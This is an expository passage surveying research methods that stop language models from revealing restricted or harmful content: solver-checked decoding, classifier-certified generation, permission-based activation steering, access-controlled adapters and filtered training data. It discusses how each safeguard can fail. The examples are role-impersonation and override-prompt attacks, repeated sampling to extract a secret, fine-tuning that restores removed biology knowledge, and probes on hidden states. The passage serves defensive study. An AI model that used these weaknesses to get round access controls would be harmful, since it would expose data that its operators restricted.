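Some rules about meaning are precise enough for a mask to enforce. A grammar for the programming language C accepts this fragment:

```
int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
*x = 16 / num;
```

It contains two possible errors. The request for memory on the first line can fail, which leaves `x` with no valid address, and `num` might be zero. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, present a system that masks tokens leading to errors like these:

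1. The program represents the unfinished code as a tree, with holes for the parts the model has yet to write.
2. Rules attached to the grammar turn the tree into logical constraints, such as "the divisor is not zero".
3. A solver, which is software for deciding whether constraints can all hold at once, looks for a way to fill the holes that satisfies them.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the program masks the token.

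In a toy language from the paper, programs can't add strings. After the model has written `str foo = "bar"`, the grammar alone would allow a plus sign next. AGDecode would block it, because `foo` must be a string and no sum can produce one.

Maghera and colleagues proved that with an ideal solver, AGDecode blocks a token exactly when no valid completion exists. They checked the core of this theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Real solvers sometimes fail to find an answer in time, so a builder has to decide whether to reject or accept the token when that happens. Rejecting it keeps the guarantee but may block good code. Accepting it lets the model continue, and a later check of the longer text may settle the question.

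In the researchers' tests, CodeLlama 13B wrote C functions for 77 tasks. Between 21.7% and 25.4% of the checks reached the five-second limit, and the program let those tokens through unverified. If a later check found an error, the program couldn't go back and replace the token responsible. The model also got stuck when it had already written the `*` that reads from an address, because every continuation then needed an unchecked address. The evaluation gives examples and solver times but not the number of finished programs the solver approved.

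If AGDecode's solver approves a finished program, the program has no null-pointer errors, divisions by zero or uninitialised variables, provided that its rules describe C correctly. The rules cover only part of the language and don't fully model memory, so they can't certify memory safety in general. They also don't check what the program is for, so a program that emails the memo to a competitor could pass.

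The same method might also enforce information-flow rules. SPA rejects an agent's plan after the model has written it. A grammar whose rules calculated labels could stop the model from writing a forbidden plan, but Maghera and colleagues did not test this.

### C-SafeGen and average risk

Nobody can write a solver rule for "helps someone make a weapon", so a guarantee about harmful text has to rely on a classifier. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, check an answer one claim at a time, where a claim is roughly a sentence:

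1. The model writes until a full stop or line break becomes likely.
2. A classifier scores the text so far. If it isn't confident enough that the text is safe, the program deletes the latest claim and the model tries again.
3. If the model keeps failing at the same point, the program adds noise to its cached keys and values to produce something different.

This both filters the model's output and constrains what it generates next. The model writes the restricted claim before the classifier checks it, but the claim is then deleted, so later claims can't build on it.

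The certificate comes from a test on N calibration prompts. The risk of an answer is 1 minus the classifier's probability that it is safe. If the average risk in the test is a, one upper limit r on the true average is the solution above a of

a ln(a/r) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − r)) = ln(1/δ) / N

where δ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. Kang and colleagues calculate a second limit from the binomial distribution and use the smaller one. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 2% and δ = 5%, the limit is about 4%. Even if every answer had a risk of zero, the limit would still be about 0.6%.

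C-SafeGen certifies that the average score from one particular classifier is probably below a bound r for prompts like those in the calibration set, but it doesn't certify any single answer. If the classifier misses a coded recipe, the recipe counts as safe. The certificate also may not cover a new kind of attack. Kang and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

In their tests, which used jailbreaks optimised against the guarded models, every configuration certified for an average risk of 10% stayed below that level. Checking claims took about 7 seconds per answer, compared with more than 40 for writing ten answers and choosing the safest. An average risk of 10% might be tolerable for rude language but would be far too high for the memo.

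Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that their resampling preserves the relative frequencies of safe answers, apart from the noise in the third step. The room-booking grammar appears to be a counterexample. Suppose each word counts as a claim and the classifier accepts only the three permitted replies and their first words. Resampling one claim at a time then produces "no room" 40% of the time, as the mask does, but the theorem requires one seventh, or about 14%. The error doesn't affect the risk certificate, which depends only on the calibration scores.

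### Steering hidden states by permission

Steering a model's hidden states, also called activations, can make restricted content less likely in any wording, while a mask acts only on specific strings. SALT uses steering on reasoning traces. Two systems from 2026 apply the same approach to access control, shifting the activations differently for each set of permissions.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces distinguishable hidden states when it comes with different permissions. Their system, AAAC, averages the hidden states for each permission class at selected layers and uses the averages as anchors. When a user asks a question, AAAC measures how far the hidden state h is from the anchor for that user's permissions, c_p. It leaves h alone if the distance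 is small and refuses to answer if the distance is very large. In between, it changes h to

h′ = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ (c_j − h)

where the sum covers the anchors c_j for permissions that the user lacks. The first term pulls h towards the permitted anchor, and the second pushes it away from the others. For example, take a single value of 4, with a permitted anchor at 0 and one forbidden anchor at 10. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the shift is −2 − 0.6, so the value becomes 1.4.

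Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, limit the change to a few directions. They found that 13 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states were enough to capture 80% of the variation caused by permissions. PERMIT projects h onto a small set of learned directions, z = Rh, converts z to a new value z̃ with weights trained for the user's permission level, and adds the difference back:

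h′ = h + αRᵀ(z̃ − z)

The rest of the model stays the same, and the added weights amount to less than 0.002% of its size.

Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on questions about five company departments. Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on hospital records, with the restricted fields in the prompt.

| Test | No access rules | Rules in the prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAC, three models: rate of restricted terms in answers | 2.5–4.7% | 1.8–3.3% | 0.5–0.9% |
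| AAAC, three models: successful attacks by impersonating another role | 89–92% | 28–31% | 8–10% |
| PERMIT, Llama 3.1 8B: answers that leaked | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| PERMIT, Qwen2.5 7B: answers that leaked | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |

PERMIT's results are more impressive, because the models leaked almost every time without it and lost little usefulness with it. The score for correctly giving permitted facts fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on Llama and rose from 0.773 to 0.804 on Qwen. The first row of the table is weaker evidence, because few answers contained restricted terms even without any rules, and an answer may paraphrase a secret without using those terms.

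PERMIT can still leak, despite its leak rate of 0.0%. The rate for the same model rose to 1.0% when prompts tried to override the rules. Steering changes the model's token scores, and the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. If "Leeds" starts with a probability of 50% and steering lowers its score by 5, its probability falls to 1 / (1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. An attacker who could ask 200 times, with fresh random choices each time, would have a 74% chance of seeing "Leeds" at least once.

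The record is also still in the prompt, and the model has processed it. Sun and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and they recommend PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control. PERMIT could also complement a mask, which makes a few exact strings impossible to output but misses paraphrases.

### Adapters for authorised roles

Some companies train a model on their internal documents, which puts run-time secrets into the weights. Anyone who can use the model can then try to extract them, even if they don't have permission to read the original files. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building access control into training, using small sets of additional weights like the adapters described earlier.

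In the simplest version, the company freezes the base model's weights W and trains a separate adapter on each restricted collection. An adapter is usually the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, which take little storage. The model uses W + BA for a director's request and W alone for an employee's.

If the memo influenced only the directors' adapter, the weights and prompt in the employee's run are the same whichever office is closing, so the proof for leaving the memo out of the input works here too. This requires that the base model never trained on the memo, that the server never reuses cached computation from a director's request, and that the program loads the right adapter every time. In LOCKET, the system in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a small trained network uses a keyed token in each request to select exactly one adapter. A lookup table would be easier to verify.

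If the model uses only one adapter at a time, a company with ten restricted collections would need 1,023 adapters to cover every combination of permissions. The alternative is to merge the adapters that a user is allowed to use, typically by averaging their weights and compressing the result to the size of one adapter.

Merging can destroy what an adapter learned, because a model's layers don't just add their inputs. For example, a unit might output max(0, x), with x = −1 in the base model. Adapter A alone adds 3 to x, so the unit outputs 2. Adapter B alone subtracts 1, so the unit outputs 0. Averaging the two adapters adds 1, so the unit outputs max(0, 0) = 0 and A's contribution disappears.

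*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way of averaging adapters could prevent such interference. Adapters may interfere when their changes to the weights point in similar directions, so the researchers compared ordinary averaging with a method that averages the directions and sizes of the changes separately. On a set of factual questions, the two methods gave practically identical results with two or three merged adapters. But the merged models answered only about 0.5% of questions correctly with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral, so the test had little chance of revealing a difference. The researchers suspect that the interference arises in the model's nonlinear layers, as in the example above.

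Merging only authorised adapters doesn't expose the unauthorised ones, but the model's behaviour can reveal which adapters are active. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues measured this by testing how well a model's confidence distinguishes texts in its active subjects from other texts. Their score was about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jayaraman and colleagues use the same kind of measure to check that access control makes a difference. A high score can be good, because it suggests that the adapter carries knowledge of its subject, or bad, because it suggests that an observer could detect this. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that their system combines modules but does not provide strict isolation.

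Adapters are best suited to large, stable collections. Training one on a single memo would take much more work than leaving the memo out of a search, and the company would have to retrain the adapter whenever the plan changed.

### Filtering the training data

An adapter can restrict dangerous knowledge only if the base model doesn't already have it. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens to test whether filtering the training data could produce such a base model.

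The blocklist flagged any document containing at least two of its terms, which another model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. The strictest version removed every flagged document without using the classifier, cutting 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Both versions therefore discarded many harmless documents to avoid missing harmful ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which should discard less harmless text.

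The researchers measured the lost knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological threats. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scored each possible answer separately, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

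The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models with other safeguards, which attackers can typically undo within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains adapters to scramble a model's hidden states on harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models showed no increase in knowledge of those topics. But the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so these results don't show what a well-funded group could do.

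Filtering a model's training data fails when someone supplies the missing content in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

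The researchers point out that a person with a search tool could read the abstract without a model, so the model may add little. That is reassuring for simple questions, but an agent that can combine many papers may help more than any one paper. The same property benefits companies that keep their weights private. They could filter the training data, then let the model search a restricted biology library only when it is working for vetted researchers.

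The researchers also tried teaching models false biology to make the real facts harder to learn. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that even false texts made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test.

The test questions measure factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. The models are also small by current standards, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from permitted ones, much as an assistant could infer the closure from other documents.

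### Computed, or only kept out of the text

In the room-booking example, the mask removed "Leeds" after the model had given it a probability of 60%. The model had already computed the restricted content, so a service that returned the original scores would reveal it. The other constraints also differ in whether they prevent the model from computing restricted content or only remove it afterwards.

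| Constraint | Does the model compute the content? | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Token mask, including AGDecode | Yes | Paraphrases and choices that the rules allow |
| C-SafeGen | Yes, and it may write the content before deleting it | Claims that the classifier misses |
| AAAC and PERMIT | Yes, if the content is in the prompt or the weights | Restricted text, with a lower probability |
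| Adapter that the program doesn't load | No, if the base model and the prompt lack the content | Content that reaches the agent another way |
| Filtered training data | No, if the filter caught the content and the model can't infer it | Content from a prompt or a tool |

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, so the memo affects the model's computation even if it never affects a word of the reply. This supports the first three answers when the secret is in the prompt.

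A tester could look for such traces by training a probe to guess the closing office from the hidden states. If the memo exists only in an adapter that the program hasn't loaded, the probe can't do better than one in eight, because the hidden states are the same for every office. If the memo is in the prompt and steering hides it, the probe may well succeed even when the model's answers don't reveal the office. A failed probe would be much weaker evidence than a successful one, since a more powerful probe might still find the office.
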